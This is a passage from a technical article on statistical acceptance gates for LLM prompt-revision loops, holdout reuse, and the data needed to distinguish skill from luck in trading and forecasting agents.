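| Nothing large to gain | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Nothing large to gain | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the proposed edits included a planted improvement, PACE accepted only that edit. Greedy acceptance also kept other edits, but with the 1.5-billion-parameter model they did no lasting harm and the two rules tied. With the larger model, greedy acceptance gained 20 points less than PACE on average. Its results had a standard deviation of 30 points across the five runs, compared with 4 for PACE, so ZayxShawn claims that PACE lowers variance but does not claim that it raises the average. A conventional paired test on a fixed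 number of problems matched PACE with both models.

Any sensible gate would have detected this improvement, because 57 points is about 23 of the 40 gate problems. ZayxShawn also planted a milder instruction that lowered the score by 18 points, or about seven problems. Greedy acceptance recovered all 18 points, although 17% of its acceptances were false. PACE made no false acceptances but recovered only 14 points.

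Greedy acceptance kept changing the prompt even when there was little to gain. It is less clear whether those changes did harm. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, but with only three runs and a standard deviation of 3.0 points, that loss is not statistically significant. The largest model lost nothing, even though every accepted edit was false by ZayxShawn's definition, which includes edits that make no difference.

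### How much of SAGE's gain comes from its test?

The acceptance gate *SAGE* produced much larger gains in final performance than greedy acceptance when its designers tested both on five benchmarks with four open models. The optimiser and the budget of proposed edits and tokens were the same for both gates. The next table averages the results over the four models. "Broken" is the share of already solved questions that the model got wrong after an accepted revision.

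| Benchmark | Broken, greedy | Broken, SAGE | Final score, greedy | Final score, SAGE without its test | Final score, full SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced maths | 34.8% | 0% | 36.9 | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| Spreadsheets | 17.4% | 0% | 51.7 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| Search questions | 4.0% | 2.5% | 77.2 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| Office documents | 41.5% | 0% | 39.4 | 48.3 | 52.2 |
| Simulated household tasks | 5.9% | 2.9% | 67.7 | 72.1 | 74.5 |

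*SAGE* had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average lead of 8.7 points over greedy acceptance. Without the statistical test, it led by 6.2 points, so the test added only 2.5. Comparing answers question by question makes no difference by itself, because greedy acceptance also keeps a revision exactly when it fixes more answers than it breaks. The 6.2 points must therefore come from the heavier penalty on broken answers. The ablation has no version with the test but without the penalty, so it does not show what an ordinary significance test would have achieved.

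The fall in broken answers follows partly from the rule itself, which penalises them and caps their number. Some of the answers that greedy acceptance "broke" may also have been unstable, and might have been wrong on a second attempt with the old skill document.

The final scores are more impressive, but the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. It also omits the starting scores and the number of revisions each gate accepted. *SAGE* could have scored higher by finding better revisions or just by avoiding harmful ones. It also has three settings that were tuned on held-out data, while greedy acceptance has none. *SkillOpt* (2026), which introduced the optimiser and its greedy gate, found that validation scores tracked test performance during a search.

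Other ablations are better evidence on whether a gate helps at all than on whether a stricter one helps more. In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) evolved skills for agents that work with medical records. Skills written without validation were no better than none. The full system accepts a revision only if it brings a net gain and breaks no more answers than the current skills do when rerun. It raised one model's accuracy from 40.6% to 88.8%. Adding the same gate to five other methods improved all five on familiar kinds of task, but none on new kinds. *MultiEvoSkill* (2026) reports that removing any one condition from its gate lowered scores by 1.5 to 14.7 points, but some of those conditions check for faults such as circular dependencies, which have little to do with noise.

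### The pre-registered comparison

Hu and Tang's main study also compared four acceptance rules over whole runs. The table shows the average true gain in points with 16 gate questions. In the last column, an accepted revision is harmful if it lowered held-out accuracy.

| Rule | Question types, 1.5 billion | Question types, 7 billion | Bank messages, 1.5 billion | Maths, 1.5 billion | Harmful / accepted |
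|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 19 / 69 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 | 5 / 31 |
| Bayes threshold | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 15 / 50 |
| Exact test, 5% level | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 / 3 |

Neither of the two rules that Hu and Tang had singled out beat greedy acceptance. Over 32 paired runs, the Bayes threshold ended 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 points higher. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, with a standard error of 1.2. These results make a useful improvement from either rule unlikely, at least in these settings. The Bayes threshold did worst on maths, where its estimate of how good revisions usually are came from a single pilot run.

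The exact test accepted only three revisions in 32 runs, none of them harmful, and missed most of the available gain on question types. With 64 gate questions, it accepted 28 revisions and its average gain rose from 2.0 to 7.7 points, compared with 9.3 for greedy acceptance. It did better than greedy acceptance on maths but worse on question types.

This comparison did not include PACE. But the kind of damage ZayxShawn found when no real improvement was available did not replicate. The exploratory loss on bank messages mentioned earlier nearly vanished with new seeds.

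### Lock-in

Strict gates did better when Hu and Tang examined one decision at a time, drawing new gate questions for each. With 16 questions, greedy acceptance lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The Bayes threshold did 0.77 points better than greedy acceptance, mainly because it accepted a revision in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44%. About half of the revisions the Bayes threshold accepted were still harmful.

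The lock-in described earlier may explain why this advantage disappeared over whole runs. If a lucky revision becomes the incumbent, later revisions have to beat its inflated score, so greedy acceptance becomes stricter by itself.

Suppose, for example, that the invented trading agent's true Sharpe ratio with the Monday rule is 0.60, although it scored 1.12 on the 2024 data. A complete rewrite that is no better would need luck to add 0.52 to its score to pass. A rewrite with a true ratio of 0.90 and average luck would also fail, so lock-in can block real improvements too. But a revision that keeps the Monday rule and adds one sentence would inherit the incumbent's luck, and could pass with a tiny gain. Lock-in should therefore protect loops that make small edits less than it protects loops that rewrite the whole policy.

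Several results fit this explanation. In the full runs with 16 reused questions, the greedy rule accepted a revision in only 69 of 640 rounds (11%), compared with 44% of the isolated decisions, although the comparison is rough because the incumbents were different. In a small exploratory test with three seeds, drawing new gate questions each round raised the number of accepted revisions from 16 to 33, and the final gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points.

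Good revisions also become rarer as a prompt improves, which could produce much of the same pattern. Hu and Tang measured the true effect of every revision in some runs. The share that improved accuracy by more than 1.8 points fell from 32% in the first round to 2.3% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that looked better on the gate data fell about as fast, from 61% to 1.7%. We can't tell from these figures how much of the extra strictness came from lock-in.

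### Why the experiments disagree

ZayxShawn's experiment where no large gain was available probably had no lock-in. If the loop had stored the incumbent's score on the 40 gate problems, each acceptance would have raised that score by at least one problem. Twenty acceptances would have raised it by at least 50 percentage points, and luck could hardly produce such a rise while true accuracy fell. The loop must have scored the incumbent again each round, with new random variation in its answers. A lucky prompt lost its advantage in the next round, and another useless edit could replace it. Hu and Tang, by contrast, scored each instruction once per question and stored the result.

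In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) found similar churn when they drew new gate questions for every decision. A 4-billion-parameter model revised a strong prompt for six kinds of short maths problem, and each decision used 50 questions of each kind. The three gates differed only in the measured gain they required, and each had ten runs of 100 decisions.

| Required gain | Revisions accepted per run | Accepted revisions with no gain on test data | Runs in which test accuracy fell by over 2 points at some stage | Final gain |
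|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 12.0 | 54 of 120 | 7 of 10 | 3.7 points |
| One standard error | 3.9 | 9 of 39 | 0 of 10 | 3.4 points |
| Two standard errors | 1.2 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 10 | 1.3 points |

A margin of one standard error removed most of the useless changes with almost no loss of accuracy. A margin of two standard errors removed even more, but it also removed most of the improvement. Hamm and Zhang conclude that a loop needs a margin only if it redraws its gate questions. A loop that stores its scores and rejects ties cannot keep swapping between equally good prompts.

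The size of the available improvement matters too. ZayxShawn planted an improvement large enough for a strict gate to detect with 40 problems. Hu and Tang's revisions brought smaller gains, which rarely pass a 5% test on 16 questions. Model size may explain some of the difference in harm, since ZayxShawn found the clearest loss in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and Hu and Tang tested nothing smaller than 1.5 billion. The number of rounds explains less, because both loops ran for at least 20.

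When the gate set is extremely small, a stricter gate can also produce higher accuracy than greedy acceptance. Wang and colleagues gave several gates the same evaluation budget while a 9-billion-parameter model revised its own prompt. The greedy gate accepted the first revision that scored higher than the current prompt on three new maths problems and no lower on a few control questions. Over three seeds it accepted 22 revisions, 18 of which missed the required improvement on the full task set, and maths accuracy ended 0.8 points below where it started. BranchCert, a stricter gate, accepted three revisions, all of which met the requirement, and accuracy rose by 11.2 points.

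But the method that scored every revision on all the tasks also accepted three revisions, all correctly, and gained only 5.3 points. BranchCert probably did better because it used fewer resources per round, which let it run 12 rounds instead of 4. GEPA, which tests each revision on three problems and then scores the survivors on every task, gained 7.5 points, a statistical tie with BranchCert.

The *SAGE* results are harder to reconcile with those of Hu and Tang. Both studies compared a strict gate with greedy acceptance on reused validation data, but only *SAGE* found a large improvement in final scores. Hu and Tang did not test an extra penalty for broken answers, and their prompts were much simpler than skill documents for agents. Repeating the *SAGE* experiment with several seeds and a test-only version would help settle the question.

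### Fewer false changes do not guarantee better accuracy

The share of harmful acceptances can be a misleading measure of a loop's progress. When Hu and Tang gave greedy acceptance 256 gate questions instead of 16, that share rose slightly, from 28% to 33%, but the average true gain across the four settings also rose, from 7.2 to 11.8 points. The larger gate set let through more small mistakes, but the share of acceptances that lowered the true score by at least 1.8 points fell from 19% to 11%. It also detected more real improvements.

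A strict gate does not always make runs more alike either. In ZayxShawn's main experiment, PACE and the conventional paired test both found the planted improvement, and their results varied little between runs. In Hu and Tang's runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, final gains had a standard deviation of about 2 points under greedy acceptance, compared with 5 under the exact test. Only one of the eight exact-test runs accepted any revision, so its gain was far from those of the other seven. On bank messages, the exact test accepted no revisions and its gains did not vary, but a loop that never changes the prompt could achieve the same.

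If each accepted version goes straight into use, variation during a run can matter more than variation between final results. Hamm and Zhang tested this with a weak starting prompt shared by the same six kinds of problem. Greedy acceptance gained the most, 44 points on average. But in 7 of 15 runs, accuracy on at least one kind of problem fell more than 20 points below its starting level at some stage. Later revisions had repaired the damage by the end of every run, so a final test would not have shown it.

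A gate that rejected any revision scoring more than 5 points below the starting level on any kind of problem prevented these losses in all 15 runs, but on average it gained 6 points less than greedy acceptance. Part of that difference comes from the gate's other requirements, a margin and new questions for each decision.

Comparing revisions with the starting prompt matters because small losses can add up. If a gate compares each revision only with the incumbent, four revisions can each lower accuracy on the same kind of problem by 5 points and all pass a 5-point limit. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations with strong conflicts between kinds of problem, accuracy on at least one kind fell by more than 20 points in 20% to 58% of runs with such gates. When gates measured losses from the starting accuracy instead, this happened in under 1% of runs. *SAGE* caps each revision's loss relative to the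 incumbent, so its cap alone does not prevent this gradual decline.

### How strict should a gate be?

The right strictness depends on how often revisions help and how much is lost when the gate rejects a good one. Hu and Tang used pilot runs to find the significance level that gave the best single decisions. It was 20% to 50% on question types, where some revisions brought large gains, and 1% on bank messages, where few revisions did. A fixed 5% level would be too strict for question types and too loose for bank messages.

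ZayxShawn says PACE is the wrong tool when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a useless edit. A larger gate set or a less demanding threshold would help in that case. Making the test stricter to protect a whole run can cause it to miss real improvements. ZayxShawn tried a method that adjusts for the growing number of tests, and at a 1% level it missed even the large planted improvement.

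*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) proposes a compromise called TRUST, which controls a "false evolution rate" rather than the chance of even one false acceptance in a run. This rate is modelled on the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. A loop that accepts many good revisions can then tolerate a few bad ones. This suits an owner who cares mainly about the final policy and can undo a bad change, but it gives less protection when a single bad revision could do serious damage while in use.

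## What happens when the same held-out data are used again and again?

Once a loop has used its gate data to accept or reject a revision, those data are no longer fully held out. Even if the revising model never reads them, it receives information about them through which revisions are accepted.

Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis. The survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that classical theory assumes the analysis is chosen independently of the data, and fails when earlier results guide later choices. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) gives the usual formal model. An analyst asks k questions about a population, such as how often a given prompt produces correct answers, and may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. A mechanism estimates each answer from n sample cases. In a revision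 loop, the analyst is the revising model and the mechanism is the gate.

### A high score from coin flips

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a general version of the earlier trick of combining 51 guessing rules by majority vote. Their setting is a competition in which contestants submit answers to n yes-or-no questions and see only the share they got right. A contestant with no skill can proceed as follows:

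1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Discard every list that got less than half right.
3. Answer each question with the majority vote of the remaining lists.

A random list's score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so the lists that survive are right on about ½ + 0.4/√n of the questions. About k/2 lists survive. On a typical question, the right answer leads by 0.4k/√n votes on average, with a standard deviation of √(k/2). The vote is therefore right on a share of about

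$$\Phi\left(0.56\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right)\approx\frac12+0.23\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With 4,000 questions and 500 lists, the vote gets 58% right, while the best single list gets about 52.4%. On new questions both get 50%. Using four times as many lists doubles the apparent gain, and using four times as many questions halves it. In a short search the vote adds little to ordinary selection. With 25 lists it reaches 51.8%, and the best single list reaches 51.6%.

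Rounding the scores helps only if the rounding is coarser than the sampling noise, which is about 1.6 points for 4,000 questions. Kaggle, the platform Blum and Hardt studied, rounded to five decimal places.

An analyst can make the same mistake without trying to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. The analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new cases. Because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes, it was useless for testing the final classifier.

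### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout. The analyst can read the training data freely, but can reach the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each new version, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the version's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, return the training score.
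3. Otherwise, return the holdout score plus random noise and deduct one from a budget B.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

In a revision loop, the feedback data would serve as the training data. Testing a version that does equally well on the feedback data and the holdout reveals almost nothing about the holdout. When the two scores disagree, the noise hides the influence of any single case. Dwork and colleagues prove that this property, called differential privacy, keeps later versions from fitting the holdout too closely.

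More precisely, suppose the analyst asks about m versions. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true score until B versions have overfitted the training data. For small budgets, the constants in the proof require a holdout of

$$n\ge\frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

The number of versions enters only through a logarithm, so the main cost comes from versions that overfit.

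The constants are far too conservative for practical use. In their simulation, Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the proof requires and a threshold of 4 percentage points. With 10,000 holdout cases, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. When 20 of the attributes were slightly informative, the method still found a good classifier.

With a small gate set, however, chance alone can use up the budget quickly. Suppose a policy that answers 75% of all questions correctly is scored on 40 feedback questions and 40 gate questions. Its two scores will differ by more than 4 percentage points about 70% of the time. A budget of ten would therefore last about 14 versions, even if none of them overfitted.

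A gate can reveal less by answering only yes or no. Dwork and colleagues describe such a method, SparseValidate, which also limits the number of yeses. Suppose a gate can accept at most three revisions. Its first 19 decisions then have only 1 + 19 + 171 + 969 = 1,160 possible sequences. If the revising model learns nothing else about the gate data, those decisions can lead it to at most 1,160 twentieth revisions. Testing the twentieth revision at a significance level of 0.05/1,160 keeps the chance of accepting a useless one below 5%. Under the paired exact test, a revision that breaks no correct answers would then need to fix 15 wrong ones instead of 5.

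### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt apply similar counting to a competition's public scores. Their algorithm, the Ladder, stores the best score released so far. If a new version beats it by more than a step η, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the contestant cannot tell whether the new version narrowly missed the threshold or fell far below it.

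Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the Ladder can release only about 1/η new ones, however many versions people submit. After k versions, the probability that the released score misses the best true score so far by more than ε + η is at most

$$\exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2n+\left(\frac1\eta+2\right)\ln\frac{4k}{\eta}+1\right)$$

With a well-chosen step, the error shrinks roughly as (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √(ln k/n).

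The next table, calculated from the published bounds, shows how many cases would guarantee an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence. The figures for Thresholdout assume a budget of ten.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Cases for 100 versions | Cases for 10,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set, all versions fixed in advance | Every score | 415 | 645 |
| A new set for each version | Every score | 41,500 | 6.45 million |
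| Ladder | The best true score so far | 34,000 | 51,000 |
| Thresholdout | Every answer within the budget | 14 million | 21 million |

For 100 versions, the Ladder's guarantee requires almost as much data as a new set for every version. Its advantage appears only in much longer searches. None of the three adaptive methods can guarantee anything useful with the 16 to 256 gate questions that many prompt optimisers use.

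These are worst-case figures, and the Ladder did much better in tests. Blum and Hardt also designed a version without a preset step, which requires an improvement of one standard error of the paired difference. They call this significance test a heuristic, but the same margin removed most useless changes with little loss in Hamm and Zhang's experiment. On 4,000 questions, this version of the Ladder kept the bias from the majority-vote attack small, while ordinary scoring became steadily more misleading. It also ranked 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest in nearly the same order as Kaggle did.

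Greedy acceptance with stored scores resembles a Ladder with a tiny step, but only if the revising model does not see the scores of rejected revisions. Running several searches on the same gate data also weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one contestant uses M accounts, the Ladder needs about M times as much data.

### Why benchmarks and competitions held up

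By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) used newly collected images to check one of these benchmarks, and found no overfitting from tuning on the test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, extended the work to ImageNet.

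Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images. Reusing the old images was probably not the cause. It should have made the newest models lose the most, because researchers had had the most time to fit them to those images, but they lost less than older models. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and a much older one lost 11.0. The ranking of the models also barely changed. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the new images being slightly harder, since choosing the easiest ones restored the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

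*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem of harder images by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout, but the private part decides the winner. One contest had 24,532 submissions, scored on 59,657 public cases. A majority vote over that many random yes-or-no lists would gain about 14 points on the public score. Among the best tenth of submissions, public scores were only about 1 point higher than private scores.

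Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had larger gaps. One had split its data unevenly. Three had a public or private part with only 90 to 209 cases. The fifth had about 4,000 cases, but they came from seven people, so the effective sample was much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

### Do the reasons apply to automated search?

One explanation is that real analysts do not try to exploit the test set. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) proves better bounds for analysts who use earlier results in limited ways. A language model's revisions are not meant to exploit the test set either, but they are aimed directly at raising the score. If the prompt contains a log of every earlier idea and result, the model can also combine old successes more thoroughly than most people would.

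Another explanation is that the models being tested are similar to each other. Mania and colleagues used this similarity to guarantee accurate scores for more ImageNet classifiers than they otherwise could have. Rewrites of the same prompt should benefit too. However, similarity does not correct for luck in the incumbent's score that the rewrites share.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that the voting attack becomes harder when each question has many possible labels. This may help a prompt that sorts bank messages into 77 types, but it does not help a trading rule that predicts whether a share will rise or fall.

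Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder. Many revision loops make a similar check, which may also cause lock-in.

The biggest difference is the amount of data. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, while a loop's gate data are often about as small as the test sets in the Kaggle outliers. Hu and Tang found that with 16 gate questions, revisions accepted in the first round overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, before any reuse. After 11 to 20 rounds, the gate overstated the incumbent's gain over the starting prompt by an average of 13.6 points. Reuse may have added to the overstatement, but choosing on a small sample had already caused much of it.

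### Fresh questions, more questions or fewer looks

Using new gate questions in each round stops the luck in one round from carrying over to the next, but it leaves fewer questions for each round. Suppose an owner has 1,280 labelled questions for 20 rounds of four revisions. Each round could use 64 new questions, and a score near 50% would then have a standard error of 6.2 points. If every round reused all 1,280, the standard error would be 1.4 points. Even a deliberate voting attack with all 80 revisions would then gain only about 5.6 points, which is less than one standard error of a score on 64 questions.

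In this example, reuse is better if the owner can afford 20 times as many model calls. If model calls are expensive but labelled questions are plentiful, fresh sets make more sense. For a trading agent, truly new data arrive only as time passes.

A larger held-out set only postpones the problem, as ZayxShawn points out, because an open-ended loop keeps making comparisons, but the delay can be long. Doubling the data doubles the number of revisions the voting attack needs to reach a given gain. It delays ordinary selection among fixed versions much more, because the inflation from that selection grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of versions.

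The owner can also limit how much information from the held-out data reaches the loop by fixing the number of rounds and showing the revising model only which revisions passed. This is easy to do, but the model loses information that might help it write better revisions. Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, but Roelofs and colleagues question whether such limits made its competition results more reliable.

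### Opening the final holdout once

Even with these measures, the winning gate score is not a fair estimate of performance. A final holdout gives a fair estimate if the owner chooses the policy before opening it. If the owner sees a disappointing score and resumes the search, that score influences the next policy, and the holdout no longer gives a fair estimate for it. Opening the holdout for five finalists and reporting only the best creates the same problem, because the holdout scores then determine which policy is chosen.

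*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and turning each into a validation set after it has been used. The used test set can then make the validation gate more accurate, while a fresh one measures the next result. A trading researcher who already knows how a year turned out will find it harder to treat that year as unseen data.

### Reporting a result after the search

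A search may end with a shortlist of prompts instead of one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for this case. SIREN freezes the shortlist and tests it on questions that were not used in the search. It splits these questions in half at random, gives each prompt a weight based on its score on one half, and calculates the weighted average score on the other. It averages the results over ten splits, then bootstraps over the questions to get a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

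Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on difficult maths and law questions with 11 open models, two search methods and four search budgets. The best prompt's score on the whole pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. Its estimates were also correct about whether the tuned system beat the default in 167 of 176 comparisons, compared with 109 for the best prompt's score.

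The comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule, which gives similar weights to prompts of quite different quality. For example, two prompts that score 60% and 50% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a good prompt should beat it even without luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps partly reflect different reporting rules.

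Another method in their comparison picks the best prompt on one half of the pool, scores it on the other half and averages over repeated splits. Its results were only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best prompt's score on the whole pool, and this gap better indicates how much luck raised the winner's score. The method also better matches what an owner would do when deploying a single prompt, but its confidence intervals are less reliable when the top prompts are nearly tied.

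SIREN's guarantee covers the finished search and its frozen shortlist, not how well a second run of the same search would do. The pool stops being independent if its results guide further revisions.

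## How much history does it take to tell skill from luck?

A year of trading gives little evidence of skill, because the effect of skill on returns is small compared with the daily swings in profit.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested agents built on several language models by replaying three periods of the American stock market, each 217 to 253 trading days long. Across 26 leaderboard entries, the median 95% confidence interval for an agent's Sharpe ratio was 3.9 units wide, so an agent that scored 1 could easily have had a true ratio of −0.5 or 2.5. Returns from two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

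### Years of data for a Sharpe ratio

Statistical theory predicts intervals of about this width. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the standard error of a Sharpe ratio. For T independent returns, it is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1+\frac12 SR^2}{T}}$$

where SR is the ratio per period, before annualising. A strategy with an annual ratio of 1 has a daily ratio of only 0.063, so the term ½SR² hardly matters. Annualising multiplies both the ratio and its error by the square root of the number of periods in a year, which gives the standard error used earlier, about 1/√y after y years. After one year, a 95% interval is therefore 2 × 1.96 ≈ 3.9 units wide.

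The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A one-sided test at the 5% level finds skill when the measured ratio is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass 80% of the time, a strategy's true ratio S must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, so

$$S=\frac{1.645+0.84}{\sqrt y}\quad\text{and}\quad y\approx\frac{6.2}{S^2}$$

The last column of the next table divides the 5% among 100 trials, as an owner might after choosing the best of 100 versions.

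| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years needed, one trial | Years needed, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 68 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 17 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

A two-sided test would need 31 years instead of 25 for a ratio of 0.5, and 8 instead of 6 for a ratio of 1.

*What survives honest evaluation?* calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and would still fall short of 2 about half the time. It needs 17 years to have an 80% chance of passing the one-sided test. The paper also tested a well-known trend-following strategy on nine years of held-out data. The strategy gained 55% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, which was not significant. A portfolio with random weights had a ratio of 0.55 over the same period.

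These calculations assume independent returns. Lo warns that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 does not generally give the right annual ratio. For example, if each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the next month's, and the correlation falls by a factor of five with each additional month between returns, multiplying by √12 overstates the annual ratio by about 20%.

The calculations also assume that a strategy stays equally good for the whole period. Few owners would expect this over 25 years, and a change in market regime could make the oldest data misleading. Agents built on language models have even less usable history, because the model may have read about any year before its training cutoff. One model Wang tested had a cutoff of January 2026, which left less than ten months of clean data.

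A gate usually compares a revision with the incumbent, which takes less data if their returns are highly correlated. If the correlation is ρ and the true gain in Sharpe ratio is Δ, the time needed is roughly

$$y\approx\frac{6.2\times2(1-\rho)}{\Delta^2}$$

The Monday rule raised the invented agent's measured ratio by 0.24. If that were the rule's true effect, detecting it would take about 11 years of new data at the correlation of 0.95 assumed earlier, or about two years at 0.99.

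### Questions needed to compare two forecasters

Some agents forecast events instead of trading, and researchers often grade them with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

$$(p-y)^2$$

Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers events whose true probability is 50%. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 every time. One who says 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36, averaging 0.26. The true difference in average score is 0.01, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead. After 400, the chance is about 2%.

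More generally, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by δ loses δ² per question on average, with a standard deviation of about δ when the true chance is near 50%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level therefore requires

$$N\approx\frac{6.2}{\delta^2}$$

independent questions. This has the same form as the calculation for trading, with questions in place of years and the forecaster's error in place of the Sharpe ratio. An error of 10 percentage points takes about 620 questions to detect, and an error of 5 points takes about 2,500. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation for deciding how many questions a new test of language models should contain.

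When neither forecaster is perfect, the noise in comparing them depends on the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on each question. Both usually do badly on the same hard questions, so much of the noise cancels. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) compared two models whose scores on individual games had a correlation of 0.969. The standard error of the difference was therefore √(2 × 0.031), or about a quarter, of the standard error of one model's average score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) bootstraps the per-question differences for the same reason. Comparing two separate confidence intervals could miss a forecaster that is slightly better on every question.

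In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that differences between questions explained 62% of the variation in scores across 12 versions of a forecasting system, while differences between versions explained only 2.7%. In one comparison, every method did about as well as chance on questions about whether share prices would rise.

### Many outcomes, few independent events

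The number of outcomes in a dataset can greatly overstate the evidence. Murphy's main test had 791 outcomes, but 591 of them came from just 200 questions that each resolved at several dates. The other 200 came from prediction markets, where Murphy's agent scored 2.3 points higher than a baseline that copied the market price, on a 100-point index based on the Brier score. This difference was not significant. The agent was 0.1 points behind the baseline on questions asked on 26 October 2025 and 5.1 points ahead on questions asked two weeks later.

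Different questions can also depend on the same event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. If the forecaster assumes that a particular candidate will win the presidential election, they will do very well or very badly on many of the questions.

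If the score differences on every pair of questions have a correlation of ρ, n questions carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 620 questions are worth about 19, and no number of questions can be worth more than 20. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend several separate backtest periods. The forecasts must start from different dates too, so that one election is an open question in only one of the periods.

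Trading histories have the same problem. *Hard to Fool* tested a rule that every morning sold options on a fund tracking the S&P 500. The rule made money, before costs, on 95% of days and lost heavily when the market fell suddenly. The test covered 629 trading days, but the worst weeks in its first stage came from three market shocks between April 2024 and April 2025. A similar rule for a Nasdaq fund had its worst weeks during the same shocks, so it added little evidence about how often such losses happen.

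A single year can also favour one type of revision. In Wang's three periods, a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 17% in 2020, lost 19% in 2022 and gained 12% in 2026 up to November. A revision that only made an agent hold more shares would probably have passed a gate in 2020 or 2026 and failed one in 2022.

### Random validation days

How the owner divides the history also matters. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, gave AI agents futures data with the contract names and dates hidden. Each agent built a statistical model to predict how the contracts would rank by risk-adjusted return over the next 20 trading days. Most of the prompts let the agents choose how to validate their models. The researchers then scored the models on four later years by the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes.

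In 28 runs, the agent validated on randomly chosen days. In 26 of these, it reported a validation score more than 0.2 higher than its score in the later years, a large error given that the typical score in those years was only about 0.11. In the 115 runs where the agent split the data by time, the median difference was −0.009.

The random split failed because neighbouring days have almost the same outcomes. The 20-day return that starts on a Tuesday shares 19 of its days with the one that starts on Wednesday, and the input data barely change overnight. If Tuesday is in the training data and Wednesday is in the validation data, a model can score well on Wednesday by memorising Tuesday.

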